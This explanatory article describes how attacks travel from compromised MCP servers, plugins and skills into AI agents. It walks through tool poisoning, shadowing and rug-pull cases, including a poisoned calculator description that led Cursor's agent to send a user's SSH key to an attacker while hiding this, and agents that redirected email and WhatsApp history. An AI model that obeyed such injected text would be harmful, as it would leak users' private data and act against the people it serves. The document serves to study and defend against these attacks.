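# How attacks on AI agents spread upward from compromised tools, plugins and MCP servers

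## How an AI agent is connected to its tools

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again until the task is finished. The tools are outside services and programs, such as a search engine, a company database or a command line. They give the model current information and the means to act, which it lacks on its own. Most software for building agents can now reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched in November 2024. Arcade, a vendor of agent software, says MCP became the de facto standard in about April 2025. Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current revision on 28 July 2026, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its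 main developer kits, a figure that probably reflects automated software builds as much as people.

An AI agent sends requests to a tool and receives text back. Whoever controls the tool controls that text and, in some setups, code that runs on the user's machine.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it will be dry enough for lunch outdoors in Geneva tomorrow. The model's training data contain no forecast for tomorrow, but the assistant has a weather forecast tool. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. Here, the context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and a list of the available tools with their descriptions. The model uses this context to produce a short plan and a structured request to call the tool, with "Geneva" as the place and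 "tomorrow" as the date.

The model cannot contact the weather service itself, so the surrounding software picks out the request from the model's output and sends it. The date is in the wrong form, and the service returns an error saying that it needs a calendar date. The software adds the error to the context, which also contains the first request, and runs the model again. The model writes a second request with the date in the right form, and the service returns a forecast of rain from eleven o'clock. On the next run, the model makes no further requests and advises the user to book a table inside.

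The error message changed what the agent did next, as the protocol's designers intended. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, recommends passing errors such as a wrongly formatted date to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. An agent that ignored what its tools returned would be useless, so a defence cannot simply stop tool output from influencing the model's next step.

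### Four layers

The weather request passed through four layers, from the user's goal at the top to the tool at the bottom.

| Layer | What it contains | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|
| User's goal | What the person wants done | A dry lunch |
| Reasoning | The language model, working from its context | Choosing the forecast tool; correcting the date |
| Execution | The software that carries out calls, including any framework (a library for building agents) | Sending the call; adding the reply to the context |
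| Tools | Outside services and their code | The weather service |

Commands pass down from the user to the tools, as the agent turns the user's request into a plan and the plan into calls to outside programs. The tools send descriptions, results and errors up to the model. Descriptions usually arrive before the agent has called anything, because the model needs to know what the tools do in order to choose among them. Connecting a tool can therefore be enough to expose the model to text written by the tool's author.

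*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, divides agent systems differently, into four parts: infrastructure, protocol and tools, agent behaviour, and the model. It uses these divisions to match a method of security testing to each part. The division into goal, reasoning, execution and tools follows the path of a request, which makes it easier to say how far up a compromise has spread.

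### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the traffic between the execution layer and the tools. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program or service that offers tools, data and prompt templates to a host. The host contains a separate client for each server, and that client handles the connection. MCP's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates one client to connect to Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another to reach a server for local files.

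Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. However, the *Architecture overview* explains that the host application combines the tools of all connected servers into a single registry for the model. A host with many servers can load the tool descriptions gradually. Even so, descriptions from two servers that cannot exchange messages may appear side by side in the same context.

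The client sends the server a `tools/list` request to learn which tools it offers. Each entry in the reply has a name, a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. In the official documentation, a weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for any location worldwide", and its schema requires a location and allows a choice of units. Each argument also has its own short description. An entry may also include a display title, an output schema, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

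The server's author writes all of this. The specification recommends a length and a character set for names, but defines the description only as a human-readable account of what the tool does. In practice the model also reads the description and relies on it to choose a tool, so attackers hide instructions there (tool poisoning). Names need to be unique only within one server. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix.

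To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments the model has chosen. The reply may contain text, images, audio, links to further material or structured data, and the host adds it to the conversation. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also recommends that makers of host applications always let a person refuse a call, but the general overview of Model Context Protocol states that the protocol cannot itself enforce such principles.

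Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompt templates. A resource is a piece of data, such as a file or the layout of a database. Under Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the host application determines how to use it. One application might let the user pick resources from a list, while another might add them to the context automatically. A prompt template is a ready-made message that the user selects, often by typing a slash command. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of server features describes prompts as controlled by the user, resources by the application and tools by the model.

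These labels can mislead because they describe only who triggers a feature. The server supplies the feature's text to the model, whoever triggers it. According to the Model Context Protocol page on prompts, the user decides when to use a template, and the server defines its content. The server also supplies tool descriptions and the contents of the resources it delivers.

### Local and remote servers

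A server can run locally or remotely. The client launches a local server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement known as stdio. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of these transports states that messages mean the same on both, so a local weather tool looks the same to the model as a remote one.

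Local and remote servers pose considerably different security risks. A local server is software that the user has installed, and unless the host confines it, it can generally read and change whatever the user's account can. A remote server lacks this access to the machine, but its operator can change its behaviour at any time without the user installing anything. A remote server also typically serves many clients, while a local one serves a single client, so one compromised remote server may reach many agents at once.

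### What changed in July 2026

Much of the research on MCP security predates the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 and describes an exchange between client and server that has since changed. Client and server used to begin with a handshake and then maintain a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and what the client supports. A client can first send a `server/discover` request to learn what the server supports, or it can list or call tools without doing so.

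The revision also stopped servers from sending their own requests. In earlier versions, a server could, during a task, ask the user for a missing detail or ask the host's model to generate text, a feature called sampling. Now a server that needs something returns a reply marked as requiring input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Sampling is being phased out but will keep working for at least twelve months from the release.

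Tool lists have become somewhat more predictable. A server can no longer offer different lists to different connections, but it may vary the list by the caller's permissions, and the list may still change over time. Clients can subscribe to change notices, and each list includes a hint about how long it stays fresh (five minutes in the documentation's example). The revision also tightened authorization, but tool descriptions and results reach the model as before.

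Older accounts of the protocol still apply wherever people have not upgraded, because software that supports both generations can detect an older counterpart and fall back to the handshake. The maintainers have moved to a six-month schedule, and the target date for the next revision is 30 March 2027, according to a Model Context Protocol post of 11 November 2026.

### Plugins, extensions and skills

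MCP servers are one of several ways to add abilities to an agent, and people use the names for the others loosely. A plugin is an installable package that extends a host application. It may hold several kinds of component. For example, *experimental ext skills*, a repository of the MCP project, refers to bundles of skills, servers, subordinate agents and configuration in a single artifact. An editor extension is a program that runs inside a code editor, usually with the editor's access to files. Some extensions contain a complete coding assistant, while others only add a function that an assistant can use.

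A skill consists mainly of instructions. Willison, in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, says one specialized agent could be built from a folder of Markdown files (plain text with light formatting) and perhaps a few example scripts. According to Agent Skills, the site for the format's open standard, the agent loads the full instructions only when a task calls for them, and may then run code from the same package. A weather skill might explain how to compare two forecasts and include a script to do the arithmetic. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025) distinguishes skills from MCP by function, with MCP connecting the model to third-party tools and skills teaching it how to do tasks.

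MCP servers and skills also differ in where their code runs. An MCP server handles calls in its own process or on its own computer, while a skill has no process of its own. The model reads the skill's text, and the agent's execution layer runs its scripts.

The line between skills and MCP servers has become less clear during 2026. A Model Context Protocol working group has finalized an official extension for distributing skills through MCP servers, and Arcade reports that OpenAI added support for it to its plugins on 26 August. Microsoft's *Discover Agent Skills from MCP servers in .NET* (2026) describes the appeal for a large organization, where a central team can publish a skill once and every agent picks it up on demand without a new deployment. This also means that an agent's instructions may come from a server at the moment of use, whereas previously a developer would have copied them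 in beforehand.

The similarities between plugins, extensions, skills and servers matter more for security than their differences. Each can add text by an outside author to the model's context and introduce code that runs in a layer below the model.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written program that looks up a customer by name sends the database a fixed command and sends the name separately, so nothing in the name can alter the command. Language models have no equivalent separation. The model receives its context, including the developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the forecast for Geneva, as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a continuation from all of it.

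Hosts do mark the source of each part of the sequence, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's output. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the preference is a learned tendency that can fail. If the forecast contained an instruction to do something else after the rainfall figures, the model would have to infer that the instruction was part of the data and carried no authority. It will often infer this correctly, but nothing in the way it processes text guarantees that.

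Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The term comes from Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. Earlier discussion of prompt injection centred on users who typed in instructions to override the developer's. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker needs no access to the conversation if the application will retrieve text the attacker has prepared. They demonstrated these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, and argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions.

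An attacker who controls a tool can reach an agent's context more dependably than one who plants text on a web page and has to wait for the agent to fetch it. The tool's description can enter the context whenever the host loads its list of tools, and a result enters with every call. The description is also useful to the attacker because, as Yang and colleagues observe, the model takes it in "as trusted context".

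## What it means for an attack to travel upward from a tool

Upward propagation is the spread of a compromise from the tool layer to the execution layer, the reasoning layer or both. It starts when an attacker controls something that a tool supplies, such as a description, a result, an error message or code. It has occurred once that material makes a higher layer do something it would not have done with an uncompromised tool. Suppose an attacker takes over the weather service and returns a dry forecast for a wet day in Geneva. If the agent then recommends a table outside, the compromise has reached the reasoning layer, even though the user's goal of a dry lunch has not changed.

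The alternative name, "backward propagation", does not appear to have a settled definition in the security literature, and it is unrelated to backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks. Most authors use the term "cross-layer propagation" for movement in any direction. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces an attack from manipulated input to unsafe action, then to stored state and other systems. One starting point it lists is tool-return injection, in which a tool's output carries an attacker's content back to the model.

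### What does not count

An attack that begins in the user's prompt travels downward, from the request to the model and then to the tools. In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks by whether the user or the agent brings in the hostile material. When the agent fetches it during normal work, the user is usually the victim, and a filter on the user's input will not detect it.

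An ordinary tool bug has no attacker behind it, but a wrong forecast caused by a bug reaches the model by the same route as a planted one and may do as much damage. Yang and colleagues point out that an MCP server is ordinary code and can have ordinary flaws, including command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command. An attacker can exploit a flaw to take over a tool, and the attack may then spread upward. But many attacks on servers stop at the server. *AgentBound* (2025), a study of how to confine MCP servers, puts conventional attacks, such as tampering with a server's database commands, in a separate category because they do not interfere with the model directly.

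A dishonest tool can also steal data that the agent had to give it anyway. If a user asks for a translation of a contract, the translation service needs the contract, and a dishonest operator can keep a copy. That breaches confidentiality, but the agent has behaved exactly as it would have with an honest service. If the tool's description had led the agent to attach the client list as well, it would have changed what the agent did, and the theft of the list would depend on upward propagation.

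### Which way is up

Diagrams of AI agents differ on whether tools are "below" the model. Several published schemes put the model, or the text it reads, in the first layer and the tools in a later one.

| Scheme | Model | Tools and their suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Chen: four layers | Reads the first layer, context and instructions | Second layer (tools and actions); fourth layer (plugins, skills, outside services) |
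| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues: three tiers | First tier, cognition | Second tier, execution |
| MAESTRO: seven layers | Layer 1, foundation model | Layer 3 (MCP servers, tool definitions); Layer 7 (outside services) |
| Chu: seven layers | First layer, foundation | Fourth layer (tool execution); sixth layer (ecosystem) |

In all four, the layer number falls as a compromise moves from a tool to the model, so a reader who pictures layer 1 at the bottom would call this movement downward. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the step from thinking to acting in both directions, labeling it "vertical escalation" and stating in the same passage that the cognitive failure "descends" to the execution tier.

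The schemes differ because they serve different purposes. Xu and Chen order their layers by the stages of an attack, from entry to execution, persistence and amplification. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues order theirs by how much autonomy an agent has, with societies of agents at the top. They also classify indirect prompt injection by where the weakness originates rather than where the harm occurs, so a hostile tool result counts as a cognitive attack even if the damage is a deleted file. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, wants layers that help a designer decide where to put each defence. Chu argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, and that sorting threats by type hides this.

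*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing an AI system's risks throughout its life. It has seven layers, from foundation models up to the "agent ecosystem", where agents interact with users and businesses. A security team using it would look for a hostile MCP server in Layer 3 and for the outside service behind that server in Layer 7. MAESTRO's documentation adds a cross-layer category for cascading failures, which it describes as the usual source of the most valuable findings. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, expands the seven layers to ten in three domains, so a finding about "Layer 3" needs to include the framework's version number.

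With the user's goal at the top, "up" means against the flow of authority, because commands and permissions come from the user and a tool is supposed to serve them. This picture is limited because it gives each tool a single place. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead divides an agent's operation into stages: initialization, input, memory, decision and execution. In its account, a plugin or skill enters at initialization, while a tool's response enters at input. One supplier may therefore reach the agent twice, by different routes and at different times.

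### The runtime supply loop

Developers of conventional software choose their libraries before release and can check each one. Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent assembles much of what it depends on while it is running. The model picks documents, services and tools that seem to fit the task, so nobody can list them all beforehand. An attacker can tamper only with the agent's surroundings, without touching the model, the developer's instructions or the hosting.

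Jiang and colleagues describe a cycle they call the "Agentic Runtime Supply Loop". The agent takes in data, which shapes the model's choice of tool. The surrounding software loads that tool's code and runs it with particular arguments and permissions. The tool's output returns to the agent's environment, where it becomes data for a later choice. If an attacker has influenced the output, it returns as "tainted context". The word "tainted" comes from the analysis of conventional programs, where it describes data from an untrusted source.

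In a conventional supply chain, libraries feed into a product but the product doesn't feed back into them, so an inspector can start with the suppliers and work forward in a single pass. An agent works in a loop, where a tool that passed inspection when it was installed can affect which tool the agent chooses next and what it sends to that tool. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) adds that a single poisoned output in the conversation can influence rounds long after the agent first used it.

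According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), tainted content is dangerous when it re-enters a context from which the agent can still take high-risk actions. A conventional program may read the same tainted file safely if the file's text never reaches the model. Jiang and colleagues synthesized earlier research and ran no new experiment on the loop, so their paper explains how tainted content can return but doesn't measure how often it does.

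### Five conditions for harm

An attack that starts in a tool does harm only if all of these hold:

1. The attacker controls something the tool supplies.
2. The host passes it up.
3. The layer above believes it, obeys it or runs it.
4. The agent has permission to do harm.
5. Nothing stops the action.

Control, passage and acceptance together amount to upward propagation. Permission and the lack of a barrier decide whether anyone suffers from it.

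An attacker can gain some control over a server without the user ever having chosen to trust them, though some security specialists would object that whoever controls a server already has the user's trust. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes the case of an attacker who compromises a component that a legitimate server depends on, without changing the server's own code. The user chose the server and perhaps trusts its author, but neither of them chose the attacker. The framework also covers impostors that copy a trusted server's name, description and tool signatures.

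How far an attack travels upward from a tool can depend on the host, which can shorten the tool's result, label it or withhold it from the model. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) compared three agents and found that the model refused hostile content at a different rate in Hermes than in the other two. The researchers traced the difference to a label showing where the material came from, which Hermes attaches before the model runs. When the researchers added similar labels to tool output and memory, the results moved in the same direction. The same hostile text may therefore succeed in one host and fail in another that uses the same model.

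Acceptance is the hardest condition to predict. A model that usually disregards instructions in tool output has much less evidence of an attack when a tool returns a plausible false number, and its judgement is irrelevant if the host runs the tool's code without consulting it. An attack can also fail after the model agrees to a hostile request. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* reports that in one of the combinations tested with OpenClaw, an autonomous agent framework, the model complied every time but no attack reached execution. The success rate for those runs would be 100% if compliance counted as success, but zero if only completed actions did.

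Harm may not always require permission in the usual sense, because an agent with no power to act can still give its user false medical or financial advice, and the user may act on it. Where permissions do matter, reviewing them one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Neither is malicious, but an agent with both can send private files to a stranger.

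The barrier might be a permission check, a spending limit or a person who has to approve the action. *AGENTWARD* proposes that each stage make its own check, so that approval at input does not guarantee approval at execution. This gives a defender several chances to stop an attack that has already misled the model. But a barrier has to distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones. Jiang and colleagues observe that operating-system controls cannot do this when the agent is authorized to take the action and only the context makes it wrong, as when an agent with permission to delete files deletes the wrong one.

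### Instructions, false data and code

Attackers can send three kinds of material up from a tool: instructions, false data and code. Instructions work only if the model follows them. False data work if the model treats them as true. Code works when the execution layer runs it, regardless of how the model interprets the accompanying text.

One package can carry more than one kind of attack. A malicious skill might contain both a written instruction to the model and a script that runs on installation, and removing the instruction would leave the script in place. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of published attacks on agents, counts such a case as two attacks because one depends on the model following instructions and the other on executable code.

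With code, it can also be unclear where the tool layer ends. A local server that reads the user's private files from its own process does harm without affecting any layer above it. But if the server's code rewrites the host's settings, or the host loads a compromised plugin into its own process, the attack has reached the execution layer. The attacker may then be able to change what the model receives or which calls the software sends.

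False data is the easiest of the three to overlook because a result may contain nothing that looks like an attack. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a leaked token to change the contact details a service returns. An agent that trusts those details may then write to the wrong person without being instructed to.

### A wrong exchange rate

An agent that pays a company's bills from a dollar account might receive an invoice for 1,000 euros and ask a currency tool for the exchange rate. The true rate is 1.08 dollars per euro, but an attacker controls the tool, which returns 1.80. The agent multiplies correctly and pays 1,800 dollars instead of 1,080.

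The attacker controlled a result, the host added it to the context, and the model treated it as true. The agent had permission to pay invoices, and no check compared the rate with another source or held back an unusually large payment. This met all five conditions, although the agent followed no hostile instruction. The agent also had the right goal throughout, which was to pay a real invoice that the company owed.

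Checks on the tool itself might also find nothing wrong. Jiang and colleagues list four requirements for secure tool use: the agent must reach the tool it intended to use, the tool must suit the user's purpose, it must stay within its authority, and its code must match the authenticated version. A currency service could meet all four even if its operator falsifies the exchange rate.

The wrong rate could equally be a bug, caused by a clerk who swapped two digits. The model would receive the same number and make the same payment. In either case, a search for suspicious instructions would miss the wrong rate, but comparing it with a second source would catch it, provided that source did not take its figures from the first.

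### Exposure to many servers

Each additional server gives an attacker another place to start. Suppose that over some period an attacker compromises any given server with probability p. The server then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the servers are independent, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one falls is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent uses ten servers and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. With fifty servers it is about 39%. The 1% is illustrative rather than measured, and the chance will differ between servers in practice. If one of the ten had a 10% chance and the other nine stayed at 1%, the total would rise to about 17.8%.

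The formula covers only the chance that an attacker controls a server. Estimating harm also requires the chance that the remaining conditions hold. If one in five compromised servers led to harm, which is again only an assumption, the figure for ten servers would fall from 9.6% to about 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption because servers often share code. In the extreme case, ten servers might all rely on one library and be open to attack only through it. If that library had a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of losing at least one server would be 1% rather than 9.6%, but all ten would be compromised together. Shared code can therefore make a compromise less likely than it would be if the servers were independent, but much more damaging.

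The formula also treats each server as if it could do damage only through its own tools, so with ten servers it leaves out 45 pairs that could interact. Descriptions from several servers may share one context, and *AgentBound* describes how a poisoned description on one server can change the address that the agent asks a benign server to fetch. Tools that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together, such as one that reads files and one that sends email.

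### Insertion and activation

Truong-Le and colleagues also counted the attacks in the literature. They screened 186 sources, with a cutoff in July 2026, and extracted 284 distinct attacks from the 98 they kept. The largest of their eight classes, with 70 attacks, covers tools, MCP and the action layer. Prompt injection appeared in more papers (38, against 21 for the tool class) but accounted for only 57 attacks, and skills and supply chains for 51.

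These figures measure what researchers have written about and, as the review cautions, do not show how common or severe the attacks are in the real world. The 70 attacks also do not correspond exactly to upward propagation, because the review classifies some hostile tool outputs as prompt injection and malicious skills as supply-chain attacks. The total depends heavily on what counts as a separate attack. Before the team reconciled their lists, two coders had found 280 and 251 attacks, and only 164 of the 367 different entries appeared on both lists. They agreed more closely on classification, choosing the same class for 79% of the shared entries that they could compare.

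The review's more durable contribution is to separate insertion, when an attacker plants something, from activation, when it takes effect. Between the two, the agent has to encounter the material and interpret it. Several of the most frequent pairings in the review involve tools or skills:

| Where the attacker inserts it | When it takes effect | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description or schema | The agent selects or calls a tool | 33 |
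| Skill package or file | The agent runs or builds code | 22 |
| Tool output or resource | The model processes it immediately | 18 |
| Skill package or file | The user or agent installs, loads or updates it | 11 |

An attack inserted in a tool's output can activate almost immediately, but one in a description or skill may sit unused for months. A test on the day of installation may therefore miss an attack that depends on a later task. The agent may also have changed by then. A description that could do little in March, when the agent could only search the web, may lead to a theft in June if the user has since connected an email account.

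## Poisoned tool descriptions

A tool's description can change what an agent does even if the agent never calls that tool. The model reads all the tool descriptions in its context together, so text in one can affect how it uses the other tools.

### From the server to the harm

Suppose an assistant has one tool that fetches weather forecasts and another that reads the user's files, and an attacker has taken over the weather server.

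1. Server: the attacker adds an instruction to the weather tool's description, below the honest account of what the tool does.
2. Host: the host asks the server for its list of tools and receives the altered description.
3. Context: the host places the description in the model's context, beside the user's request.
4. Plan: the user asks about lunch outdoors. The model follows the added instruction and plans a step that nobody asked for, such as opening a private file.
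5. Call to another tool: the execution layer opens the file with the file reader, which works as designed.
6. Harm: the agent includes the file's contents in its request for a forecast, and the attacker receives them.

The forecast may be accurate, and the user may notice nothing. The compromise reaches the reasoning layer at the fourth step, before the agent calls either tool.

Agent frameworks usually pass a server's tool descriptions to the model without checking them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of eleven popular frameworks and found that none validated the descriptions. Whether the model then follows malicious instructions in a description varies greatly, and the attacks in their tests succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs across 18 models. An attacker can also put instructions in the short descriptions of individual arguments,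 which the model relies on to fill them in.

The security company Trail of Bits, in *Jumping the line* (2025), called this "line jumping" because the text reaches the model ahead of two of the protocol's safeguards, user consent and isolation between servers. The November 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the host has normally loaded the descriptions by then. Isolation prevents a malicious server from sending messages to a trusted one, but the malicious server's description can lead the model to carry data between them. In the example from Trail of Bits, a description caused the assistant to add a harmful command to the ones it wrote for the user, and the attack did not require anyone to call the malicious tool.

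### The calculator that collected private files

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The term refers to malicious instructions in a tool description that the model can read but the user normally does not see. Invariant Labs researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer ran two experiments on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

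For the first, they connected Cursor to a server with a tool that added two numbers and accepted free text as a third argument. Hidden instructions in the tool's description directed the agent to read two files before using the tool and to pass their contents in that argument. One was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically contains credentials for other services. The other was a private SSH key, which can let anyone who has it log in to the user's other machines. The instructions also directed the agent to keep the user from noticing.

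The agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server along with the numbers. Cursor asked for approval before running the tool, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid most of what the agent was about to send. Even the expanded view left out the key. Refusing would have prevented the theft, but the user had no apparent reason to refuse a request to add two numbers. The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before the call, so that they can notice leaks of this kind.

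A local server usually runs with the user's own permissions, so the calculator's code could have read the key and sent it away without involving the model. For a server like that, a poisoned description mainly makes the attack harder to spot, because a reviewer would find no code that opens private files. The description is far more useful to an attacker when the server is remote or confined, since the agent can fetch data that the server cannot reach. It also lets the attacker use the agent's other connections, such as an email account that the user has allowed a different server to access.

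*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the calculator attack on seven applications in November 2025. Cursor still read the files and passed on their contents without a warning. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the attack, while Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow gave partial protection. The researchers conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model.

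Huang and colleagues have mixed evidence for this conclusion. Claude Desktop and Claude Code gave different results with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which supports it. But Cursor ran with its default selection of several models, which may have contributed to its failure. Huang and colleagues also attribute the three successful defences to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the same applications might fail with a more compliant model.

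### The redirected email

In the second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server that provided a tool for sending email and a malicious server that provided another calculator. The calculator's description contained a false rule that the email tool had to send every message to an address the attacker controlled. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead.

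The email tool worked correctly, delivering the message to the valid address it received. The calculator did not need to run, so a record of the agent's tool calls could contain only calls to the trusted server. Invariant Labs notes that the changed recipient appeared in the interaction log only in the arguments of the email call.

User approval was unlikely to stop this attack. Under the protocol, the host should ask the user to approve a tool call, but the damage came from a description that the host had loaded earlier. A dialog for the email call would show the name of a tool that the user trusted and had just asked the agent to use, so the user would have found the problem only by checking the address.

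Showing every argument in full would help users who read them. According to Huang and colleagues, the dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contain all the arguments, but users have to scroll sideways to see long ones. Trail of Bits adds that people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well. A developer working in an unfamiliar programming language may see an entire harmful command and still approve it.

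In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked 20 participants, most with experience in software or AI, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock directory of 13. Fifteen people chose at least one of the four malicious servers. When the researchers then told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to identify them, one person found all four and eight found none.

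The participants knew that the directory was a simulation, so some may have been less careful than they would be with their own computers. But nine said that in real use they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five said they habitually let applications such as Cursor run tools without asking.

### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs' disclosure also described two variants. Tool shadowing, as in the email experiment, uses one tool's description to change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. In a rug pull, an attacker makes a tool malicious after the user has approved it.

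| Attack | Where the attacker makes the change | Which tool does the harm | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | In the description or other metadata of a tool the attacker controls | Often the poisoned tool, which receives the stolen data, but any tool the agent can call may do it | Once the description is in the context and a suitable task arises |
| Tool shadowing | In the attacker's description, as text about somebody else's tool | The trusted tool | When the agent next uses the trusted tool |
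| Rug pull | In the description or code of a tool the user has already approved | The changed tool or another one | After approval, perhaps months later |

The three terms overlap. Shadowing is tool poisoning aimed at another tool. A rug pull is defined by when a change happens, whatever the change does, so a single attack can be all three. A rug pull may also leave the tool description unchanged, as in 2025, when an update to the postmark-mcp package added code that copied users' emails to an outside address.

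Song and colleagues call shadowing a "puppet attack", and also use the term for cases where using a trusted tool causes the agent to call the attacker's tool as well. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of defences for the protocol, separately lists name squatting, in which a malicious server gives its tool the same name as a trusted one, or a deceptively similar name. Name squatting differs from shadowing because the agent calls the wrong tool rather than misusing the right one.

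Even with a local server, a rug pull does not always require the user to install an update. Song and colleagues point out that `npx` and `uvx`, two common commands for launching local servers, can fetch a fresh copy of the package each time they run. The user may therefore run different code from the version they reviewed.

Microsoft (2026) describes how a rug pull might happen in a finance department. A team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. Later, a developer at the server's provider changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary users see. The host loads the new description without asking for approval again. When an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and attaches a summary of them to the bank-details check. The server returns a plausible answer and keeps the invoice summary.

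Each action looks legitimate by itself because the analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the company has approved the server. Microsoft presents this as a pattern based on techniques observed in 2026, but does not give the number of cases or name any affected organization.

The protocol allows tool lists to change because honest developers add tools and correct descriptions. A malicious server can ignore the July 2026 rules on announcing changes and offering every connection the same list. Clients are better protected if they compare each new description with the one the user approved, which is the idea behind pinning.

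### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes an attack that combined shadowing with a rug pull. The researchers connected an agent to `whatsapp-mcp`, a trusted server that lets it read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a server of their own that appeared only to supply a random fact of the day.

The second server's tool had a harmless description when the user installed it, but the server replaced that description the second time it started. The new description contained instructions for the agent to change the recipient's number to the attacker's when sending messages with the WhatsApp tool, and to include the user's earlier messages. At the time, some applications showed users a tool's description on installation, but according to Invariant Labs they did not notify users of later changes.

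The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent the attacker the chat history in its context. This worked only if the agent had already listed the user's chats. The agent never had to call the fact tool, and the data left through WhatsApp. WhatsApp's encryption protects messages on their way to the recipient, so it could not stop the theft when the recipient was the attacker. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped either, because the attack relied on the agent following the server's text.

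Cursor again asked for approval to send a WhatsApp message. The dialog showed only the recipient's phone number, which someone who relies on a contact list might not recognize as wrong. The message appeared to be a short greeting because the stolen history was further along the same line, out of view. Cursor's design also hid the scroll bar that would have suggested there was more to read.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read it while listing recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. This was somewhat harder than the attack through a tool description. Invariant Labs suggests that developers may train models to give tool results less authority than descriptions, and that results may be less prominent in the context, but it did not test either explanation.

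### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send

On 9 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed both of Invariant Labs' posts in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. He argued that the underlying danger comes from combining private data, untrusted instructions and a means of sending data out. A language model may act on any sufficiently convincing text in its context, whoever wrote it. If the same agent can read private data and send messages, whoever supplies the text may be able to get the data sent to them.

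On this view, the risk exists whenever developers give tools to a model that may read untrusted text, so MCP did not create it and another protocol would not remove it. MCP does make it easier to combine tools with untrusted text, because users can add servers from several suppliers to one agent. Willison thought rug pulls were easier to address than the other problems, because an application could show users the original tool description and alert them to any change. He knew of no convincing remedy for prompt injection in general.

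The calculator experiment fits his argument, although the calculator had no obvious way to send data. Cursor's access to files supplied the private data, and the tool's description supplied the untrusted instructions. The calculator call sent the data out because its arguments went to a server the attacker controlled, so removing the agent's email and web access would not have prevented the theft.

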